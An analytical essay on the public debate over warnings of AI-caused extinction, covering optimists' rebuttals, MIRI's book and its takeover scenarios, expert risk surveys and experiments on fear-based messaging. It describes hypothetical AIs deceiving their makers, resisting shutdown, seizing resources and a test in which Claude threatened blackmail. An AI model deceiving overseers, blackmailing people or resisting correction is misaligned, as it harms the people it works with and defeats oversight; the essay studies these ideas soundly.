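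Some campaigners already argue this way. One is Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *The story of AI might be this* (2026), he opens his case with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot for ten months. By contrast, Müller and Spielkamp say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that stories of salvation and doom both avoid the question of who is responsible, though both writers also take long-term risks seriously.

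The overlap has limits. Software that makes deepfake pornography does what its user asks, so giving the user better control over it would not help the victim. Copyright violations have little to do with extinction. Money spent preventing one of these problems may not be available for another, so somebody has to choose which to fund.

A more recent argument avoids much of this dispute. In October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) wrote in *Expert Comment* that the public funds and fuels AI, and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of its existential risks. That demand is reasonable whether or not the warnings are sincere or correct.

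### The argument from past panics

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, set out the optimists' case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it has no evolved urge to survive, so expecting it to decide to kill us is a category error. He called the fear a moral panic, meaning alarm out of proportion to the danger, and said that electric light, cars, radio and the internet had all set off panics too.

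Yann LeCun, an AI researcher himself, thinks these warnings are exaggerated. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom now warn about AI. LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that the wish to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not come with intelligence. He also thinks that language models understand the physical world less well than a cat, and that engineers will learn to make advanced AI safe as they build it, as they did with jet aircraft.

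These arguments are serious, but each has a gap. A system could resist being switched off without wanting to dominate anyone. A model can break into computers without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Engineers made jets safer by investigating crashes, which works only if people are left to investigate. LeCun doubts that an AI accident could be severe enough to prevent this, but whether it could is the point in dispute.

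The history of panics is a reason for some caution. In the 1890s, doctors warned that cycling would give women a permanently strained "bicycle face". The US Senate held hearings in 1954 on whether comics turned children into delinquents. Predictions of human extinction have been wrong before too, as when some newspapers made them about the first computers.

But people who collect false alarms leave out the warnings that proved right. Public health scientists objected in the 1920s when companies began adding lead to petrol, but drivers went on burning it for decades, and it damaged children's brains. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase the gases out, which prevented the worst damage, so someone who didn't know the history might mistake that warning for a false alarm.

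Even a complete list of past alarms about new technologies might not be reassuring. If a historian found 50 and judged 45 of them false, one in ten would still have been right. Nobody could sensibly ignore a warning of extinction with a one-in-ten chance of being right. The historian's figure would be a poor guide anyway, because fears about comics and fears about AI have very little in common.

People have disagreed for years about who counts as an alarmist. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that an American think tank gave its mocking "Luddite award" to a group that included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, for their fears about AI. An editorial in *Nature* defended those fears as "legitimate concerns", years before the journal complained about doomsday talk. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) compares fears of extinction to the panic over Covid. The comparison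 is awkward because Covid killed millions of people, and a government can overreact to a danger that is real.

### The cost of slowing down

Andreessen argues that slowing AI would lead to the deaths of people it could have saved. This is the optimists' best point against anyone who assumes delay is harmless. Suppose AI would lead to drugs that save 100,000 lives a year, and a pause would delay them by a year. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000.

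That seems to favour the pause, but only if it works. A pause that applied to careful developers but not reckless ones might increase the danger. The benefits are uncertain too, and the two camps disagree about them. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball says that people who develop drugs find this hard to listen to.

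Frazier makes a more moderate complaint. He thinks people who expect the end of the world presumably feel powerless to prevent it, while people who expect utopia wait for others to deliver it, and that both responses are a kind of fatalism. He wants trial programmes and laws that expire unless legislators renew them, which would suit someone worried about extinction reasonably well.

### President Trump and the "hoax"

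Trump's first response to the September warnings was about China. Asked in Dallas on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he was not, and that his worry was failing to "win AI", SmarterArticles reported. Two days later he said the dangers "won't happen" and put the American lead over China at roughly a year, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026).

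On 14 September Trump published six posts on his social network. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Truth Social posts* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in RTL Today, quotes his claim that this was "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump told the audience "the robots will not be taking over".

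A week later, Trump attributed the new warnings to "the same people" who had predicted mass death before, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). This is the weakest form of the argument from past panics. Hinton and Russell are not responsible for other people's forecasts, and strong scientific evidence supports the climate warnings that Trump considers a hoax.

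Someone could believe that AI might escape human control and still want the United States to build it first, so the argument about China doesn't depend on the danger being a hoax. But a lead in building such systems is much less useful if nobody can control them, so it matters to the race whether the warnings are true. Altman wrote that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. Trump himself said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently thinks that some AI needs a check.

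Trump's position also complicates *Nature*'s first objection, that stories about an all-powerful machine would drive nations to compete. He wants to compete even though he rejects the stories of extinction, so belief in the power of AI seems to be enough to drive competition.

Optimists also make accusations about motives. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a "psyop" connected with the elections and competition from open-source AI, Basu reported. But optimists have interests of their own. Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, Andreessen invests in AI companies, and LeCun left Meta to start a company that uses an alternative to language models. These interests don't settle whether the optimists are right, and LeCun may be right about language models.

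### Opposite complaints about regulation

*Nature*'s editors say that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulating AI, while Sacks's allies and The Daily Wire's writer think it is meant to bring about regulation. These claims cannot both be true of regulation in general, but both could be partly right if they refer to different laws. For example, a government alarmed about superintelligence might require licenses for the largest models, then feel less pressure to deal with biased software used by landlords.

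The camps agree more about who might benefit from these warnings. Andreessen borrows an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal alcohol. He compares some AI executives to the bootleggers, saying they hope for rules that keep out competitors. LeCun has accused the leaders of several AI companies of lobbying for the same reason, and Bender and Hanna distrust the same executives. But Andreessen concludes that governments should let companies large and small build AI as fast as they can, while Ball wants urgent legislation on fraud, child abuse images, copyright and deepfakes.

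Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Present-harms critics could answer that the companies expect to write rules they can tolerate. But if Trump is right that the rules would ruin the companies, the theory that warnings serve their interests is much weaker. Whether regulation would hurt the companies depends on the particular law. A licence that only three companies could afford would protect them from competitors, while the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed would stop all three from building what they are racing to build.

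## The view that the danger should be stated plainly

If AI could kill everyone, people should arguably hear that plainly, no matter who profits from the warning. Many AI researchers hold this view, though they disagree widely about how likely the disaster is. Their best-known texts are a one-sentence statement from 2023 and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### One sentence in 2023

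The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a non-profit organisation, said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A professor who privately fears extinction may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. If 300 professors do the same, each may think they are alone. A public list of signatories shows them that others share their concern.

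Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors at Chinese universities and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, urged governments to confront the danger of extinction from AI while also dealing with immediate dangers such as misinformation.

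The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, as could someone who put the chance at 95%. This helped the center collect an impressive list of signatories, but their signatures show only that they thought the risk deserved serious effort. Many of them may have thought extinction unlikely.

### The claim in the 2025 book

Two of the signatories, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have since gone much further. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if somebody builds a superintelligence using anything like today's techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

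They argue that a superintelligence would pursue goals its makers did not intend. To achieve them, it would take resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. Soares told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that flourishing people "are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

Most of the book argues that an AI could end up with goals its makers did not intend. Engineers do not write a modern model's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, without fully understanding how those numbers produce its behaviour. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the book's main comparison with human evolution. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but many of their descendants use contraception or join monasteries. Similarly,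 a company that trains a chatbot to keep users talking might end up with a system that has a goal only loosely related to that. In one of the book's parables, a chatbot called Mink prefers artificial conversation partners to real ones, so once it is powerful enough, it kills everybody and talks to artificial partners instead.

The comparison shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another. But engineers can test a model and retrain it, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system like Mink would say whatever kept its makers happy until it no longer needed them. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised a different doubt with Soares at a public event where the two also surveyed the audience (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). He suggested that language models may be better able than earlier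 kinds of AI to interpret what people want, because they learn from human writing. This would help only if the models also acted on what people want.

Yudkowsky and Soares are equally blunt about the remedy. They want a treaty banning further progress in AI, with inspections of large collections of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on countries that break the rules. Alexander thinks their assumptions call for roughly this level of response.

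### Why they refuse to soften it

The case for a duty to warn can rest on far less certainty than the book's title expresses. A surgeon must tell a patient that an operation kills one person in 20 before the patient agrees to it, even if the news is frightening and the operation is worth having. Companies that build dangerous AI put everyone at risk, including people who never use it and cannot opt out. Voting is the closest those people can come to giving or refusing consent, and they can't vote sensibly on a risk that nobody has described to them. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's case, that the pace of AI has caught governments and voters "flat-footed".

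Some campaigners still prefer to talk about lost jobs or AI-assisted terrorism, which sound less strange. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons not to:

- It is dishonest, and people notice when a speaker's stated worry is not the real one.
- It is probably unnecessary, because politicians respond better to frank talk.
- Measures against deepfakes or terrorism would not stop a superintelligence.
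- There may be too little time to introduce the public to the idea gradually.

Of these reasons, the one about remedies is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on guesses about how audiences will react. The one about honesty applies only to people who fear extinction more than AI's other risks. A union official who talks about jobs because she is worried about them, for example, is already speaking plainly.

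Softened warnings can also leave everyone thinking that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Suppose ten experts who fear extinction each tell a parliamentary committee that AI needs "careful oversight". None of them has lied, but the committee could reasonably conclude that this is an ordinary problem for some regulator, because it still doesn't know what they are afraid of.

Soares thinks something like this happened with SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says he advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares believes politicians saw it as red tape for a normal young industry, which was understandable, since annual reports are a much weaker measure than people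 would usually request if they expected everyone to die. A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares admits the episode fits both views.

His other evidence comes from collecting endorsements for the book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five gave strong praise and one gave qualified praise. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. These responses show that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning, but they are poor evidence that bluntness works better than caution, because the authors could not see how the same people would have responded to a milder book.

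Alexander points out that moderates and MIRI each believe their own message is also better public relations, which is suspiciously convenient for both. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and favours gradual measures, so a moderate message is honest for him. If the rule were to say what they believe, people would therefore make some calm statements as well as alarming ones.

### Sounding like a film

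"Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist", Yudkowsky told Albergotti. Euan Lawson, who edits a journal for family doctors, felt some of that reluctance. In a review with the same title as the book, Lawson (2025) wrote that the book's message was so melodramatic that he almost blushed to repeat it.

Embarrassment about a message is a poor guide to whether it is true, and so is the message's resemblance to a film. The film *Contagion* (2011) was about a new virus spreading around the world, but that was no reason to doubt the reports from Wuhan in January 2020. Alexander recalls that, while Covid was still limited to China, the media called fears of a pandemic "speculative" or said that worrying might distract from more immediate problems.

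The comparison is understandable, though, because the book's middle section is a story about an AI called Sable, which hides instructions in a consumer product, steals cryptocurrency and releases a virus that gives people cancer. People desperate for cures then give it more and more computing power. Alexander found this "unnecessarily dramatic", and thought each twist gave readers another chance to decide the whole thing was crazy. He also objected that the plot relies on an invented technique that makes one AI suddenly dangerous, when many experts expect several AIs to improve gradually.

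Extra details make a story more vivid but less likely, because they all have to come true. If Sable's plan had six steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the whole plan would succeed less than 2% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as only one possible route to extinction, so a reader who finds it absurd still has to consider the others.

### How small a chance is safe to ignore

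Price's "big bang, low bar" principle holds that the worse a disaster would be, the lower the acceptable risk of it. This puts most of the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms check many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. For Price, extinction is like the heart attack, so critics who call it speculative need to show that the chance is negligible. He doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be so sure.

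If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the average loss is 80 million lives. If the chance is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, the average loss is 80,000. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk but also cause 100,000 deaths by delaying new medicines. At a 1% risk, the precaution would save 40 million lives on average and is easily worth taking. At 0.001%, it would save 40,000 on average, fewer than would die because of the delay.

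Even the smaller figure is 100 times the limit Price suggests based on airline accidents, so it would still be worth paying researchers to study the danger. But a chance can be large enough to investigate and still too small to justify an expensive precaution, so Price's argument alone cannot support a treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want.

Inflated stakes can still distort this arithmetic, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. If a campaigner counts 100 trillion people who might live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to 100,000 lives lost on average, and the campaigner can demand almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Alexander's real example is the fear of overpopulation, which led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, though the predicted disaster never came. He also lists warnings about falling sperm counts, dying insects and collapsing birth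 rates. Anyone who made drastic changes in response to every such warning would do enormous damage.

Drastic precautions can also be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares would support bombing a rogue state's data centres even if the state threatened nuclear war. Anyone who applies the low bar to the risk from AI has to apply it to the risk of that war too.

### Experts who disagree, and a title that doesn't hedge

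The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 of them answered one version of a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large figures. Such results are easy to misreport. Albergotti's article originally stated that 5% of researchers believed AI would lead to extinction, which is a different claim, and later carried a correction.

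All of these figures are judgements, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk. Even a single expert may give different numbers. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere putting the existential threat at more than 50%, with no time limit. Price accepts that such estimates are rough, as the *Challenger* engineers' were, but points out that doing nothing is also a choice.

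Experts also disagree widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Field surveyed 111 people with experience or training in AI, about a tenth of those he invited. Of these, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can consider a danger exaggerated and still think it deserves attention.

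The people in Field's survey who worried least about AI also knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field concludes that campaigners should begin by explaining the concepts. However, people may learn the concepts because they are already worried, and his sample included some professional safety researchers.

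Disagreement among experts does not make the risk negligible. A reader who is 90% sure that LeCun is right and the risk is zero, but gives a 10% chance to the view that the risk is 10%, should estimate it at 1%. For her estimate to be as low as 0.001%, she would have to be 99.99% sure that LeCun is right, which is a lot of confidence to have in either side of the disagreement.

The same kind of arithmetic counts against the book's title. The case has four main steps after somebody builds a superintelligence: it pursues goals, the goals are wrong, they endanger people, and nobody can stop it. A reader who is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before, should put the chance of extinction by this route at about 66%. Getting to 95% takes nearly 99% confidence in every step. Several reviewers were much less certain than that. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong accepted the thesis but added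 "probably" before "dies". *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, which is still 2,600 times as high as 0.001%.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book's title isn't meant to convey "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. But the friend's drink is known to be poison, while people disagree about whether AI will kill everyone. A book also has room for a probability, and Alexander, who guesses that MIRI's figure is between 95% and 99%, calls its staff "kind of cagey" about it. Yudkowsky dislikes trading such numbers and would rather people said what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, according to *Yudkowsky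 on "Don't use p(doom)"*. That is useful to know, but the argument from consent requires the probability too. A surgeon who thinks an operation has a 10% chance of killing a patient, but tells her it will kill her, has not informed her. Yudkowsky and Soares appear to believe their title, so they are not misleading anyone about their own opinion, but readers still need to know that most experts who have given a figure put it far lower.

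Albergotti complains that the book's thesis cannot be disproved, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same complaint in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Researchers can test parts of the argument, for example by checking whether training gives models aims that nobody intended. The only conclusive test of the rest would be to build a superintelligence and see whether people survive. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of the result, including those who are certain it would be fine.

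### What reviewers thought of the tone and the argument

Reviewers often rated the writing and the reasoning differently. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call, but called it "such a chore to read". Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found it extremely readable but thought its argument was fatally flawed. Tom Whipple of *The Times* liked the prose, found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker disliked both the style and the argument, though he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest and "just wrong".

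Collier, in *More Was Possible*, judged the book more accessible and slightly less condescending than the same writers' earlier work, but also less coherent, with premises that were not fully explained. A gentler title would not answer that criticism of the reasoning. Stephen Marche of *The New York Times* compared reading the book to spending time with annoying students on mushrooms, which describes the experience of reading it but does not identify a mistake. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is more useful to someone deciding what to believe, because a reader can examine the questions.

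The book became a bestseller despite its bluntness. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026. But the title still put some people off in November, two months after several AI insiders had given similar warnings. Williams (2026), who had been reading about AI all year, called the title "hyperbolic" in *Book review* and said the book had not been on his reading list.

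## Do frightening stories, pictures and arguments change minds?

Experiments give only modest support to the idea that frightening messages about AI change people's minds. Critics of robot pictures and defenders of blunt warnings both assume that they do, though they disagree about what the public should hear. An article about the dangers of AI can make people less favourable towards it, at least for a few minutes. A single alarming sentence has very little effect, and researchers detected none from a picture of the Terminator by itself. Short arguments that AI could end humanity do not change most people's estimates of that risk.

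### One sentence and a picture of the Terminator

The most direct test of scary pictures is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an experiment within an online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that, according to some people, AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", which the researchers call a "Pandora's box" frame. A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither.

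The researchers presented each text either without pictures or with pictures of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly household robots, or two film villains (Skynet, with one of its Terminators, and Ultron, from the *Avengers* films). This made 16 groups of about 120 people each. Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

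The average score was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the alarming one. Only the gap between the hopeful and the alarming sentence was too large to put down to chance. It was 17% of a standard deviation (d = 0.17), the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the alarming one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

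Neither group of readers scored detectably differently from people who read no sentence, but the alarming sentence may still have had an effect. Its readers scored 0.09 points lower than people who read neither sentence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, the researchers would have needed roughly 1,700 people in each group, and they had fewer than 500.

The pictures made no detectable difference by themselves, only in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the alarming one. This gap of 0.48 is not a reliable measure of the effect of a frightening message, because it compares the most extreme pair out of 16 groups. Even if none of the material had any effect, we would expect a gap of about 0.3 points by chance between the highest and lowest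 of 16 groups of this size. It is plausible that these two groups would differ most, since some earlier research had found that pictures strengthen a text that they match. But the two groups saw different sentences as well as different pictures, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the pictures.

This suggests that an editor who puts a picture of a metal skeleton above a neutral article about hospital software probably won't turn readers against AI, though the picture might add to the effect of an article that is already alarming. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, not understanding of it, so their results don't address the main complaint about such pictures, which is that they give people a false idea of what AI is.

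### Whole articles

In May 2024, another team of researchers tested messages that were longer than one sentence and closer to real news. They gave 877 Americans a mock article of about 400 words on the risks of AI and 829 others a matching article on its benefits. A comparison group of 1,330 people read only a definition.

On a seven-point scale, people who read the article on risks supported developing AI 0.67 points less than the comparison group did, and those who read the article on benefits supported it 0.24 points more. The gap between the two articles was about 15% of the length of the scale, compared with under 5% for the two sentences in 2020. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and made people slightly less confident that science solves more problems than it creates.

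The comparison with the definition-only group is a little unfair. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule could not remove impatient people from a group that had no article to read. This matters much less when comparing the two articles, because the rule applied to both. A more interesting limit is that the frightening article covered matters such as medical errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. The clearest evidence that a frightening article changes minds is therefore mostly about present harms, and tells us little about the effect of warnings of extinction.

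Reading a whole article doesn't necessarily change people's opinions. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave students at an American university articles about AI with a hopeful frame, an alarming frame, both or neither. Neither frame on its own changed the students' opinions of AI. The article with both made them more positive, perhaps because readers relax when a writer admits the drawbacks.

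Two German experiments suggest that the effect of framing is even less reliable. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) used a news story about a chatbot that gave patients better answers than doctors did. Some of the 862 participants read a version that stressed progress, and others read one that stressed risk. Trust in the AI was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale among those who read the progress version.

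That figure applies only to people whose article described the chatbot plainly. Other participants read that it was warm and empathetic, or that it was precise and objective. The study's estimates imply that the advantage of the progress version fell to 0.03 points with the warm description (0.43 − 0.40) and to −0.05 with the precise one (0.43 − 0.48). Either description was apparently enough to cancel the effect of the framing. The study also had no neutral article, so it can't show whether the progress version raised trust or the worrying version lowered it.

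In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The article had no detectable direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. It had a small indirect effect, about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, because the hopeful version left people less afraid and less fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly more. People's existing attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it mattered far more. In the first experiment, each extra point on an index of these three was associated with 0.76 points more trust.

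Bored participants may have made these results less clear. In both experiments, about three-quarters of respondents gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. The researchers had planned to exclude such people but had to relax the rule to keep enough participants.

### Reading about catastrophe

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger material. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans with no background in computing read its "Doomsday" packet. The packet contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

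Afterwards these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 to 1. That leaves little doubt that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but this result is less reliable. People answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set after, and everyone got the sets in the same order. If the second set naturally drew more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The same problem affects the result on losing control of AI, which was inconclusive. The inconclusive result is surprising, since the packet described AI systems seeking power. People may think worse of AI in general after reading such material without accepting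 its particular claim.

The study's main purpose was to test the effects of humanlike language. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or of the systems that recommend films and products. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues pooled both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, including how people ranked the user, the developer and the AI for blame when something went wrong.

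This counts against the fear that phrases such as "going rogue" make people hold companies less responsible, but doesn't refute it. The texts were calm explanations, not reports of an AI breaking into somebody's computers, and one reading session can't show what years of such language might do.

### People who watch science fiction

It is harder to test the effect of 20 years of films in an experiment than the effect of a single sentence, so most research on science fiction compares people who watch a lot of it with people who don't.

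Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,205 participants from the 2020 picture experiment again six months later. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI in March nor any change in that support by the autumn. When asked in the first round what came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction and 13% mentioned dangers, such as a takeover, surveillance or lost jobs. Those who mentioned dangers were more hostile to AI than other participants, but those who mentioned science fiction were not.

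People who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more favourable on the five-point scale, compared with people who hardly followed it. The researchers link this to news coverage at the time, which was more often hopeful than alarming.

Watching science fiction predicted changes in attitudes only in combination with other habits. People who watched a lot of it and also followed technology news became more favourable, while those who watched a lot and often talked about technology with friends or family became less favourable. Perhaps the news encouraged a hopeful reading of the films and conversation a gloomy one, but Brewer and colleagues didn't record what anyone watched or said. All such combinations together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's later attitudes.

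*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) suggests why the overall relationship might be so weak. In its December 2022 survey of 1,035 American adults, frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to support programs that generate pictures, but also more likely to believe that these programs take artists' jobs and steal their styles. These opinions would largely cancel out on a single scale from hostile to favourable.

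*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study from 2010, found that people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. But the researchers recruited some of the participants at a London film event, which probably attracted enthusiasts.

A correlation like this cannot show which came first. Suppose enthusiasts rate robots 70 out of 100, watch ten frightening films about them and drop to 65. Everyone else starts at 50, watches none and stays there. A researcher who surveys both groups afterwards will find that the people who watched the films like robots more, even though the films lowered their opinion.

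Interviewing the same people twice, as in the 2020 study, lets the researcher see who changed, but something other than science fiction could still have caused the change. For example, a man who takes a job at a software company between the interviews may watch more science fiction with his new colleagues and also become fonder of AI.

Experiments on fiction avoid this problem, but they are rare. In one, described in a thesis by Naneva, people saw identical robots, but some believed the robots were fictional. Those who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes, both to these robots and to robots in general. The label "fiction" seems to make a robot less appealing, which fits the idea that people expect fictional robots to cause trouble. Research findings point in several directions, and *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian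 review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the genre's effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

### An evening at Harvard

Most of these studies measured support, trust or general opinion. None asked people what probability they assign to AI destroying humanity, which is the estimate Yudkowsky and Soares want to change. Kestin and Soares did ask this at their public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after.

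The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and these two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ones (40–60% and 60–80%), so the median could rise by 20 points even if only a few people in the middle moved up one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

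People who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiar with the argument | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
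| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The simplest explanation is that newcomers were hearing the case for the first time, while the others had already taken it into account. Only two experts changed their minds, so the expert figures are no evidence that knowledge makes the argument less convincing.

The speaker, Soares, and the moderator, Kestin, wrote this study themselves. Soares was promoting a book and a cause, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Kestin did put objections to him in front of the audience. But the study had no comparison group, and another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the results overstate how persuasive it was.

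The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the event can't show how the talk would affect people who wouldn't have chosen to attend.

### Arguments on paper

Members of the general public changed their views much less when they read an argument by themselves. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal study published by the research group AI Impacts in September 2024, covered about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or take away much of humanity's power, read one of eleven short texts, and then estimated it again.

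AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument close to the main one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people will build highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. It is followed by a counterargument that it is unclear whether AI would tend to have bad goals.

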